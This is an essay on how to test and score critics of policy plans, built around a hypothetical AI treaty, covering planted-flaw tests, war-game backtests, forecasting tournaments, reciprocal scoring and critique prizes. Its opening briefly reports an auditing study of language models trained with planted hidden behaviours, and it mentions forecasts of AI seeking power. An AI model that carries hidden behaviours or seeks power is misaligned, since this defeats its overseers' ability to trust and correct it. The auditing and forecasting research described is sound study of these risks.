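Nine wrong guesses don't lower the investigator's score, so these scores are hit rates with no penalty for false alarms. They also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator passed more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the overall average implies a pass rate of only about 31% on models that had learned from example conversations. A critic's hit rate therefore partly reflects how well the flaws were hidden.

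Sheshadri and colleagues could at least confirm that the flaws were there. They tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its hidden behaviour, and every model showed that behaviour more strongly than the original model did. Someone who plants a flaw in a plan can't do a similar check, because they can't run the plan 50 times to see whether it fails.

### A test for strategy critics

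Nobody seems to have published a planted-flaw test on a policy plan, but these studies suggest how one could work.

Suppose an examiner has a 40-page draft of the AI treaty. Someone who knows the subject but isn't one of the critics adds flaws to it. They could schedule the first inspections for a year before the monitoring devices exist, present a 2% yearly risk of breakdown as the total risk over 14 years, or delete the clause that says who may enter military bases. Afterwards everyone can agree that these are flaws, because the dates conflict, the arithmetic is wrong, or a necessary clause is missing.

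The examiner can't plant "the rival will cheat" as a flaw, because nobody knows whether it is one. The test therefore leaves out most of the forecasting, which is the part of a critic's work that most needs checking. The examiner can come a little closer to testing forecasting by planting a false claim about history, such as that past weapons inspectors always got the access governments had promised them.

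A flaw doesn't help to rank critics if they all find it or all miss it. The examiner should try the flaws on a few other readers first and keep those that about half of them find. By the same formula as before, it takes 35 planted flaws to tell a critic who finds half of them from one who finds 30%. Four documents with ten flaws each would be enough. A critic could read them in a few weeks, and nobody would have to wait for events to settle as many objections.

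Suppose two critics read the same draft with ten planted flaws. One lists everything that might be wrong and the other only what seems important. (The figures are invented.)

| | Lists everything | Lists little |
|---|---|---|
| Objections made | 60 | 6 |
| Planted flaws found | 8 | 4 |
| Real flaws that nobody planted | 12 | 1 |
| False alarms | 40 | 1 |
| Hit rate | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
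| Precision, counting only planted flaws as right | 8 of 60 (13%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Precision, counting every real flaw as right | 20 of 60 (33%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

Which critic is more useful depends on how long it takes to check an objection. At three hours each, the long list takes 180 hours to check and yields 20 real flaws, while the short one takes 18 hours and yields five. Finding the 15 additional flaws therefore takes another 162 hours, or about 11 hours per flaw. That time is well spent if one of them would have made the treaty fail, but not if they are all as minor as the missing rule about inspectors who fall ill. Reporting only the hit rate would encourage critics to list every objection they can think of.

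The row for real flaws that nobody planted is the hardest to fill in. If the examiner counts these flaws as false alarms, critics lose marks for correct criticisms, and the first critic's precision drops from 33% to 13%. Xi and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using papers that had already passed peer review, and an examiner could start with a plan that several experts have checked for flaws.

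Another approach is to ask the document's owners. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated search for defects in a set of 102 tasks for testing AI systems. The makers of the tasks confirmed 12 defects, including some that made tasks impossible to solve. They could check whether a task was solvable by trying it. A treaty's drafters could confirm that a clause was missing, but they could only offer another opinion on whether the rival would cheat, and they have a reason to defend their draft. It is probably best to leave objections like the one about cheating ungraded and report how many there were.

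Planted flaws can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If the first critic found 80% of the planted flaws and also 12 real ones, the draft probably had about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 real flaws, so about three remain. Litvak suggests a similar correction for research papers. But the second critic's results give 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 real flaws in the same draft, so one of the estimates must be badly wrong. The second is based on a single real flaw, and both assume that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Litvak notes that the correction also fails for any kind of error that nobody catches, because it would mean dividing by zero.

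### The war games of 1964

Past plans let examiners test critics on real flaws instead of invented ones. In a *backtest*, an examiner who knows how a plan turned out gives it to critics without telling them the outcome. Gallop's torpedo experiment was a backtest of an engineering plan, since the examiners knew which risks the original team had missed. There seems to be no published backtest of a policy plan, but the Sigma war games on Vietnam show what one would involve.

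The Pentagon ran the first of its two 1964 games from 6 to 9 April. According to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, there were three teams of about 15 players each. They concluded that American air power would have little effect on the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, who needed only 15 tons of supplies a day. Even a very successful bombing campaign would probably let that much through. This objection does well on the tests for a decisive one because it included a mechanism and a number.

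The second game, that September, included people who would help decide on the war, among them the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. It simulated a bombing campaign against North Vietnam that gradually grew heavier. The referees ruled that the American side had destroyed every target on its original list, but North Vietnamese forces kept moving south. The conclusions were that bombing would stiffen the North's will to resist and that raising enough troops would weaken support for the government at home. In March 1965 President Johnson began a gradual bombing campaign. It didn't stop the North, and the war became deeply unpopular.

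Harold Ford writes in a history for the CIA that policymakers ignored war-game results that didn't support their enthusiasm for bombing. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, says the games "should have mattered but didn't".

The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a notice for an event about the games, calls them a "chillingly accurate forecast". That judgement was made in hindsight, and the second game also contained much that never happened. By its last day the American side had bombed China, was facing a Chinese division in northern Laos and was planning landings in North Vietnam. An admirer can count the conclusion about bombing as a forecast and dismiss the war with China as part of the game, while a sceptic can call that war a false alarm. Nobody can say which is right, because the players didn't list their predictions.

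Some of the matches also took little foresight, because many American moves in the game closely followed contingency plans that the Pentagon already had. In the game's timeline, the president sent Marines to Vietnam on 26 February 1965, and real Marines landed at Da Nang on 8 March. The referees decided what effects the bombing had, so the accurate conclusion about bombing may owe as much to them as to the players.

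A fairer test is possible because the Hoover Institution holds original documents from six Sigma games, played between 1962 and 1967. One person could copy out every claim about the future from all six, including the dull and embarrassing ones, and other people could check each claim against what happened. We could then calculate the games' precision, the share of their claims that proved correct, instead of relying on a few famous hits. The test would not cover war games on other subjects, which historians may have forgotten because their predictions were wrong.

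### Critics who don't know the ending

To backtest a living critic, the examiner has to hide how the case turned out, which is hopeless for a case as well known as Vietnam. Critics can identify obscure cases too. The *BMJ* researchers changed the titles and locations in their test papers, but some reviewers still discovered through literature searches that the papers came from published articles. Some of them then guessed that someone had corrupted the papers and looked harder for errors.

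If a backtest used only failed plans, critics could soon guess that every plan had failed. The examiner should also include plans that worked, and count the dangers critics warned of that never occurred.

A language model trained only on texts written before 1965 wouldn't know how the Vietnam War ended. An examiner could give it the bombing plan, compare its objections with what happened, and repeat this with hundreds of old plans. But later knowledge can get into the training data through a modern introduction to an old book or a wrongly dated scan. There is also far less text from before 1965 than modern models learn from, so the model would probably be a weaker critic, and a client would learn little from its score about how well a current model would do.

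A more practical test uses the date when a model's training data ends. If the data stops in September 2024, an examiner can give the model a plan from around that time and ask what will go wrong. Xi and colleagues used the same idea when they chose papers that first appeared online after January 2025, which the models were less likely to have seen. They warn that cutoff dates aren't fully reliable, because companies may add newer material in later stages of training. The method also works only for failures that show up within a few years. It could test a critic of a new export rule, but not a critic of a treaty meant to last until 2040.

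### From the test to the treaty

Critics who do well on these tests may still do badly on a treaty about superintelligence, because the flaw that ruins the treaty may be one that nobody has thought of and so could not have planted in a test. Suppose a critic finds 70% of the flaws that resemble planted ones and 10% of the rest. If the treaty's serious flaws are split evenly between the two kinds, the critic will find 40% of them, rather than the 70% we would expect from the test. Litvak has the same reservation about research papers, since nobody knows how often each kind of error occurs in real ones.

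At Midway, at Central Command and in the Sigma games, people had thought of the flaw but others didn't act on it, which is some evidence that a lack of imagination isn't always the problem. These cases may be unusual, though, because when nobody predicts a failure, there is no warning memo for historians to find.

Backtests avoid the problem of invented flaws, but they use plans made in a world without superintelligence. A critic who did well on old arms treaties has probably learned something about inspectors and about governments that break promises, both of which an AI treaty would involve. Those results are much weaker evidence that the critic can judge whether AI systems could help one side cheat, or whether researchers would recognise a wrong answer about alignment.

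A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. If critics know that somebody has planted errors in a treaty and still miss a conflict between two of its dates, they will probably miss such conflicts in real plans, like the one in the draft of Plan A.

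## Scoring objections by forecasts and by agreement among judges

Other methods score an objection to the plan itself, rather than testing the critic on other documents. Suppose the officials weighing the AI treaty hear that it will fail because nobody can keep track of the chips. They could break the objection into forecasts about the next year or two and see how those turn out. They could also pay a group of good judges for agreeing with one another about the objection, a method that has worked better than one might expect.

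### Turning an objection into forecasts

"Chips can't be tracked" is too vague to score, because any system will lose some chips. The critic and the officials settle on a claim that could prove false, "No system ready by 2030 could account for 95% of the advanced AI chips in both countries". They then choose signposts, give each a deadline, and write down how likely each one is if the claim is true and if it is false. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

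| Signpost | Deadline | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial loses more than 5% of 1,000 tagged chips | December 2027 | 80% | 20% |
| A red team makes a tracking device report a false location | June 2028 | 90% | 50% |
| A government confirms that smugglers moved 10,000 chips | December 2028 | 70% | 30% |

The critic is 80% sure of the claim and the officials are 30% sure. The critic's forecast for the trial is therefore 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, and the officials' is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%.

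The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. If the trial loses too many chips and the red team fools the device, but no government confirms any smuggling on that scale, the scores are as follows.

| Signpost | Happened? | Critic's forecast | Critic's score | Officials' forecast | Officials' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost chips | Yes | 68% | 0.10 | 38% | 0.38 |
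| False location | Yes | 82% | 0.03 | 62% | 0.14 |
| Smuggling | No | 62% | 0.38 | 42% | 0.18 |
| Average | | | 0.17 | | 0.24 |

Exaggeration doesn't pay under this rule. If someone believes that an event has probability *p* and states *q*, their expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. A critic who believed 68% but said 95% to sound convincing would expect a score of 0.29 instead of 0.22.

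The results of three forecasts are very weak evidence about who forecasts better, but stronger evidence about whether the claim is true. The lost chips are four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the fooled device is 1.8 times as likely, and the absence of smuggling is 0.43 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios gives about 3.1 to one in favour of the claim, so the officials should raise their probability that it is true from 30% to 57%.

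Whether that matters depends on the alternatives. Suppose the treaty has a 46% chance of success if inspectors can track the chips and 26% if they can't. When the officials put the chance that inspectors can't at 30%, the treaty's overall chance of success was 40%. At 57%, it is 34.6%, slightly below the licensing law's 35%, so the officials should switch. But the multiplication that gave 57% assumes that the signposts are independent once we know whether the claim is true, and a device that reports false locations might be why the trial lost its chips. If the officials decide that the fooled device adds nothing to the failed trial, they reach only 42%, and the treaty's chance of success is 37.5%, still higher than the law's. Because the margin is so small, they would do well to run another trial before dropping the treaty.

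Forecasts that depend on a policy are easy to misread. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of forecasting how many Americans will die of COVID-19 with and without a government mask mandate. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with the mandate, because a government is most likely to require masks when many people are dying. Similarly, forecasters might expect more conflict if the treaty is signed, because leaders would probably sign only after a frightening incident. The paper proposes asking what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged, and comparing the answer with an ordinary forecast.

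The officials can also score the objection by whether it makes its readers' forecasts more accurate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose recording people's forecasts before and after they read an argument and measuring how much their Brier scores improve. If a reader puts the chance of a failed trial at 40%, then moves to 60% after reading the critic's memo, the memo earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 if the trial fails. If the trial succeeds, it loses the same amount. This method penalizes a persuasive memo that moves people the wrong way, which ordinary debate doesn't do.

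### Finding signposts worth watching

The signposts for the chips objection were chosen without any particular method. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a more systematic way to find signposts, for the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded. A *conditional tree* puts a distant outcome at the end and earlier events at the branching points, each with a figure for how much it would raise or lower the chance of the outcome.

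The distant outcome in this study was AI causing human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Each estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to have definite answers. One was whether by 2030 AI systems will have done any of several drastic things, such as freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year or keeping 5% of its voters out of a national election.

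Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how much each would change their minds. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's *value of information*, which is high only if the answer has a decent chance of changing a forecaster's view.

A rough version of this measure uses the Brier score. Someone who is 50% sure that chips can't be tracked expects a score of 0.25 on that claim. The result of the trial would move them to 80% or 20%, and either way their expected score would be 0.16, so the trial removes 36% of the uncertainty. A public confession by the rival government that it had hidden a million chips would settle the matter. But if the confession has a 2% chance of happening when the claim is true and none when it is false, waiting for it removes only about 1% of the uncertainty.

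The researchers compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the website questions. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

The signposts were still weak in absolute terms. The best question for 2030, on frozen assets and elections, would remove 3.55% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, and the best website question would remove 0.28%. These figures come from just eight people making hard judgements, some in a minute or less. The figures measure how far people expect to change their minds, and nobody can check whether they do until the events happen or fail to happen.

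The structure of a tree can matter as much as its probabilities. A critic may think about the treaty in terms of smuggling routes, and an official in terms of what each leader wants, so each tree includes questions the other leaves out. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing the other person's tree and filling in one's own probabilities. It's easier to find fault with someone's tree than to draw a good one from scratch, and a disagreement about one branch is easier to investigate than a disagreement about the whole treaty.

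### When an early sign can stand in for a late outcome

Judging a plan by early signs assumes that those signs are connected to the later outcome in the right way. In medicine, this assumption has sometimes been badly wrong.

In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but they also killed people in some other way.

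In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out two conditions for a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement that replaces a late outcome in a trial. It must predict the outcome, and it must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Under the second condition, patients with the same early result should have the same chance of survival whichever treatment they received. Heartbeat regularity failed this condition for the heart drugs, since patients with equally regular heartbeats were more likely to die if they had taken the drugs.

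A treaty could fail it too. Suppose the chance of avoiding a race to superintelligence is 70% when inspectors can account for nearly all chips and 30% when they can't, and the treaty raises the chance of good accounting from 30% to 80%. Judging by this early sign, the treaty raises the chance of avoiding a race by 0.5 × 40 = 20 percentage points. But perhaps it also drives the rival to search for algorithms that need few chips, which lowers that chance by 25 points whether or not anyone tracks the chips. The treaty then lowers the chance of avoiding a race by five points overall, even though every report on chip tracking shows progress.

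It can help to combine several early signs, as the economist Susan Athey and colleagues (2019) do with a *surrogate index*, the late outcome predicted from all the early ones together. They tried it on a Californian job-training programme. With employment figures from the first year and a half, researchers could have estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with smaller standard errors than they got by waiting. The index still has to capture the programme's whole effect on the late outcome. It also has to be built from people whose early and late outcomes are both known, and the link between the two has to be the same for people in the new programme. Researchers can use records of past workers to build an index for job training, but they have no such records for treaties on superintelligence because there haven't been any.

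So the tagged-chip trial is good evidence on whether inspectors can track chips, which is close to what it measures. Its relevance to whether the treaty will succeed depends on the officials' figures of 46% and 26%, which no signpost in the example tests.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to settle long-range disagreements on a much larger scale. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answering questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Participants forecast first alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading what another team had written. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the tournament rewarded participants both for accurate forecasts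 and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, including extinction, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds over the four months, although they could earn money by persuading others.

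In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when they ran less risk of embarrassment. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that they expected AI to be dangerous later and not yet. In the online discussion of the results, some participants gave more mundane reasons, saying that comment threads were slow, with replies that could take more than a week, and that people ran out of energy. According to one comment there, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

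The gap may also be partly due to who signed up. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement have worried about AI for years.

The format of the question may also affect forecasts. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in X") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament didn't test that.

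By 2025 the first short-range questions had answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether either side had been more accurate on them. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but the typical individual didn't beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

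Equal accuracy overall conceals different mistakes.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did, in July 2025 |
| Average probability given to the outcomes on four AI benchmarks | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four occurred |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
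| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts expected faster change on all of these. They were closer on AI, where change came faster than either group expected, and further off on green technology, where it came slower. The AI results don't show that the people worried about AI were right about catastrophe, because rapid progress and catastrophe are separate predictions and only the first has been resolved.

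Accuracy on the settled questions had no significant correlation with views on any of the long-range risks. A client who picked the most accurate quarter of participants would have got roughly the same range of opinions about extinction as everyone else held. This may be partly because the questions couldn't separate the people most concerned about AI from those least concerned. The tournament's report found surprisingly high agreement between the two groups on 45 shorter-range indicators. If both groups expect the same things over the next three years, what happens in those years can't show which group is right about 2100.

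In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project to find questions on which people worried about AI and sceptics would differ. It brought together 11 of each, whose typical estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12% respectively. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that the two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The worried group cared most about whether researchers would solve alignment, and the sceptics about whether AI would be caught seeking power or helping to develop lethal technologies. Near-term economic effects wouldn't have changed either group's views much. Anyone choosing forecasting questions for the chips objection should therefore ask both the critic and the officials what would change their minds. Otherwise the critic may win every forecast without giving the officials a reason to reconsider.

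The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Signposts can't help with a question that will never have an answer, such as how the treaty would have done without the clause on military bases. *Reciprocal scoring* instead compares forecasts with each other. The organiser splits forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median, again using the squared difference.

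If the other team's members are able and careful, a forecaster's best guess at what they will say should be the forecaster's own best guess at the truth. But forecasters can also win by matching each other with less effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who get a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, all look up a figure and say 100 million, or all do serious modelling and say 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if one of the three is known always to do the work, and people who do the work tend to reach the same answer, the other two have to do it as well. The method therefore needs forecasters with a reputation for effort, and the organisers have to keep friends on opposite teams from conferring.

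The researchers tested the payment scheme on ten questions whose answers would be known within a month, including the price of oil and the number of COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to one of three schemes. In one, the five people with the most accurate forecasts would each get $100. In another, the $100 prizes went to the people who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third, winners were drawn at random.

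| Scheme | Median error on best guesses | Median error on whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random prize | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Scores are in standard deviations from the random-prize group's mean, and lower is better. Rewarding people for matching the panel worked as well as rewarding them for accuracy when the researchers scored best guesses, and slightly but significantly worse when they scored the range of values people thought possible. Both rewards led to better scores than a random prize.

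This result supports the incentive, but it is limited evidence about long-range questions, because the panel was better than the participants at the kind of question tested. Trying to match a good panel's judgments moves people towards the truth, but nobody knows whether there is a good panel for questions about superintelligence.

In August 2020 the researchers used the method on questions without answers. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020, then how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 means identical. The top choice, a bundle of mask rules, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, was forecast to save more than 40,000 lives. Both the agreement and the top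 choice looked like something a government could use.

Later research partly supports the ranking. It also found that contact tracing and bans on only large gatherings were among the weaker measures, but the evidence for stay-at-home orders, the forecasters' favourite single policy, is weak. The forecasts of total deaths could be checked against the actual numbers, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 had died by the end of September. The comparisons between policies could still be right, because errors in the totals may largely cancel when one forecast is subtracted from another. But anyone who took the teams' agreement as a sign that they understood the pandemic would have underestimated how many people would die.

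When the researchers surveyed the forecasters anonymously, 12 of the 19 who replied said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes shaded their answers, by about 15% on average.

For the chips objection, officials could ask two such teams for the treaty's chance of success, first as things stand and then assuming nobody can track the chips. If one team's median falls from 41% to 27% and the other's from 39% to 26%, the teams estimate that the objection, if true, would lower the treaty's chance of success by 13 or 14 percentage points. The officials can compare that drop with the treaty's five-point lead over the licensing law. They get this estimate without waiting for 2040, but the teams haven't checked whether the objection is true.

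The method is poor at finding new objections, especially the most original ones, which few people would think of. Suppose a forecaster learns something important from an untranslated article. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it too, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it, so the forecaster should use it. But if each has a 1% chance, the chance that all of them miss it rises to about 61%, and the forecaster will probably earn more by ignoring it. Officials can avoid this problem by giving both teams the critic's objection in writing before anyone forecasts.

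### Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring rewards the answer others will give. In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec published a method that can reward a minority answer. His *Bayesian truth serum* asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how many people will give each answer. It gives the highest scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

Let *a* be the share of people who gave a certain answer, and *g* the geometric mean of everybody's predictions of that share. Let *p* be one person's own prediction. That person's score is

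ln(*a* ÷ *g*) for the answer they gave + the sum, over all the answers, of *a* × ln(*p* ÷ *a*).

The first part pays for a surprisingly common answer. The second part penalises bad predictions, and is zero for a perfect one. (Prelec allows the second part to carry any positive weight. Here the weight is one, which makes everybody's scores add up to zero.)

Suppose ten judges decide whether the chips objection is sound. Four say it is, and each predicts that 30% of the judges will call it sound. The other six say it is unsound, and each predicts 20%. The geometric means of the predictions are 23.5% for "sound" and 75.8% for "unsound".

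| | Judges who say "sound" | Judges who say "unsound" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 40% | 60% |
| Score for the answer | ln(0.40 ÷ 0.235) = 0.53 | ln(0.60 ÷ 0.758) = −0.23 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Total | 0.51 | −0.34 |

The minority does better, because 40% is more than people expected.

Judges can expect to score best here by answering honestly, because people treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about what others think. A judge who finds the objection sound will usually expect that view to be more common than the other judges do, and will therefore expect the group to underestimate it. Prelec proved that honest answers are then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a large group whose members would all draw the same conclusions from the same opinion, and ten judges with different training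 probably don't meet those conditions. Lehmann (2024) reviews the many variants proposed since then and suggests that the simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and use.

Prelec and two colleagues later used the same idea to pick out correct answers. Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The people who know that it's Harrisburg also know that most others will get it wrong, so "no", the correct answer, is more common than predicted. The same method might pick out an objection that only specialists understand, as long as the specialists know they are in the minority.

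Karger and colleagues found the opposite problem among the specialists most worried about AI in the persuasion tournament, who overestimated how high other people's forecasts of AI risk would be. Truth serum would tend to lower the score of a high forecast because fewer people agreed with it than its supporters had predicted. Participants who were better at predicting others' views also gave lower estimates of every risk. But it's easier to predict a group's views when one's own are close to them, so this pattern is weaker evidence for the lower estimates than some people took it to be.

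### Noise and shared mistakes

Both payment schemes assume that able people who examine an argument carefully will reach roughly the same judgment, but studies of peer review suggest that they often disagree.

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. That is better than chance, since committees accepting papers at random at the same rates would have disagreed on well over a third. In 2021 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the experiment, traced what had become of the papers. Reviewers' scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at picking out good ones.

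Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, though, so they may have been too close in quality for reviewers to tell apart. A plan's owner who has already thrown out the hopeless objections faces a similar problem, because the remaining ones may also be close in quality.

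Averaging the marks of more judges can reduce this kind of noise. A 2010 review of 48 studies of journal reviewing found an average agreement between reviewers of 0.34, where 1 is perfect. At that level of agreement, a standard formula gives the average of *k* judges a reliability of 0.34*k* ÷ (1 + 0.34(*k* − 1)). That is 0.61 for three judges and 0.80 for eight, so two panels of eight drawn from the same pool would give an objection much the same mark.

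But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the judges share, perhaps because they trained in the same field or read the same essays, and a scheme that rewards agreement rewards that mistake. The Mathematical Olympiad question shows how such a scheme can penalize the more accurate forecaster. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster had given a 50% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level by 2025, and had been scored against the superforecasters, who gave 2.3%. The forecaster's penalty would have been (0.50 − 0.023)² = 0.23, while somebody who copied the superforecasters would have had no penalty. AI did reach that level by 2025, so when both are scored against the outcome, the first forecaster's penalty is 0.25 and the copyist's is 0.95.

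Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions", and that this risk is greatest for questions about policies nobody has adopted. Whenever a team forecasts something that events will settle, they want it to predict the other team's forecast too, so that organisers can later check how closely skill at the two tasks is correlated. The 2021 experiment suggests that the correlation is strong for questions a month ahead. Nobody knows how fast it weakens over longer periods, and for the treaty it would have to hold for fourteen years.

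## Prizes that pay for changing someone's mind

The officials weighing the AI treaty could also offer money to anyone who talks them out of a mistake. They would state what they believe, read the objections, and pay for the ones that change their minds. They wouldn't need planted flaws or a date on which events settle a forecast. This fits the idea that an objection is valuable only if it improves the choice of plan. But the officials themselves would judge whether they had changed their minds, and they might change them for a bad reason.

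Most of these contests come from effective altruism and its neighbours. GiveWell, which recommends charities according to how much good it estimates they do per dollar, ran a Change Our Mind Contest in 2022. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) invited criticism of effective altruism in general. Beckstead announced a prize from the Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Open Philanthropy (2023) later ran a smaller successor. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers standing bounties to critics of *AI 2027*.

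| Offer | What earns money | Entries | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, 2022 | A change to a cost-effectiveness estimate that could matter to the result | 49 | $99,500, plus $20,000 for an earlier critique |
| Effective altruism contest, 2022 | Changing a judge's mind about something important | 341 | $120,000 |
| Future Fund, 2022 | Moving a stated probability past a fixed threshold | – | Up to $1.5 million each, very probably never paid |
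| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Changing judges' beliefs about AI (67% of the mark) and clarifying concepts (33%) | 135 | $225,000 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Errors, changed minds and alternative scenarios | Open-ended | $100 per error, at least $250 for a changed mind, $2,500 for a scenario |

### Corrections to a calculation

GiveWell pointed its critics to six published cost-effectiveness analyses. If a critic finds a wrong formula in one, GiveWell can fix it and see how much the result changes.

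One of the two $20,000 first prizes went to Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, who proposed six changes to the analysis of a water chlorination programme. GiveWell thought they had probably found a small error in one calculation. It conceded that it had not accounted for the decline in diarrhoea deaths over time. It rejected some of the other changes and put off deciding on the rest. It expected its estimate for the programme to change by very roughly 5% to 10%.

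The critique that inspired the contest had a larger effect. In July 2022, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that GiveWell should treat the long-term benefits of deworming as fading over time rather than staying constant. GiveWell expected this to lower its deworming estimate by 10% to 30%, and reckoned that the change would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. It gave the institute $20,000. (The gain from the correction is smaller than the money it moves, because it depends on how much more good that money would do elsewhere.)

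GiveWell's *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022) said that strong criticism might change how GiveWell allocated millions of dollars. When it announced the winners that December, GiveWell expected the entries to shift money between programmes but not to change which charities it recommended.

Some mistaken criticisms were still useful. Several critics thought that GiveWell's malaria analysis left out indirect deaths. The analysis included them, but the calculation the critics distrusted was faulty for another reason, and GiveWell had a corrected version that it hadn't yet published. Someone grading with an answer key would have marked those objections wrong, but GiveWell could still use them as a sign that the correction was urgent.

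The bounties on *AI 2027* produced a more dramatic correction. Its timeline model predicted when AI would be able to do an AI researcher's coding work faster and more cheaply than a person. One version of the model followed AI's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. The modellers gave about a 40% chance to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take

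4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

On that curve, AI can do tasks of any length within four years, however weak it is at the start. A reader, Peter Johnson, changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for superhuman coding was still in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions to *AI 2027*, the modellers admitted that they had built the curve in a quick-and-dirty way. They still thought recent trends supported it, and said that nobody should apply it to arbitrary starting points.

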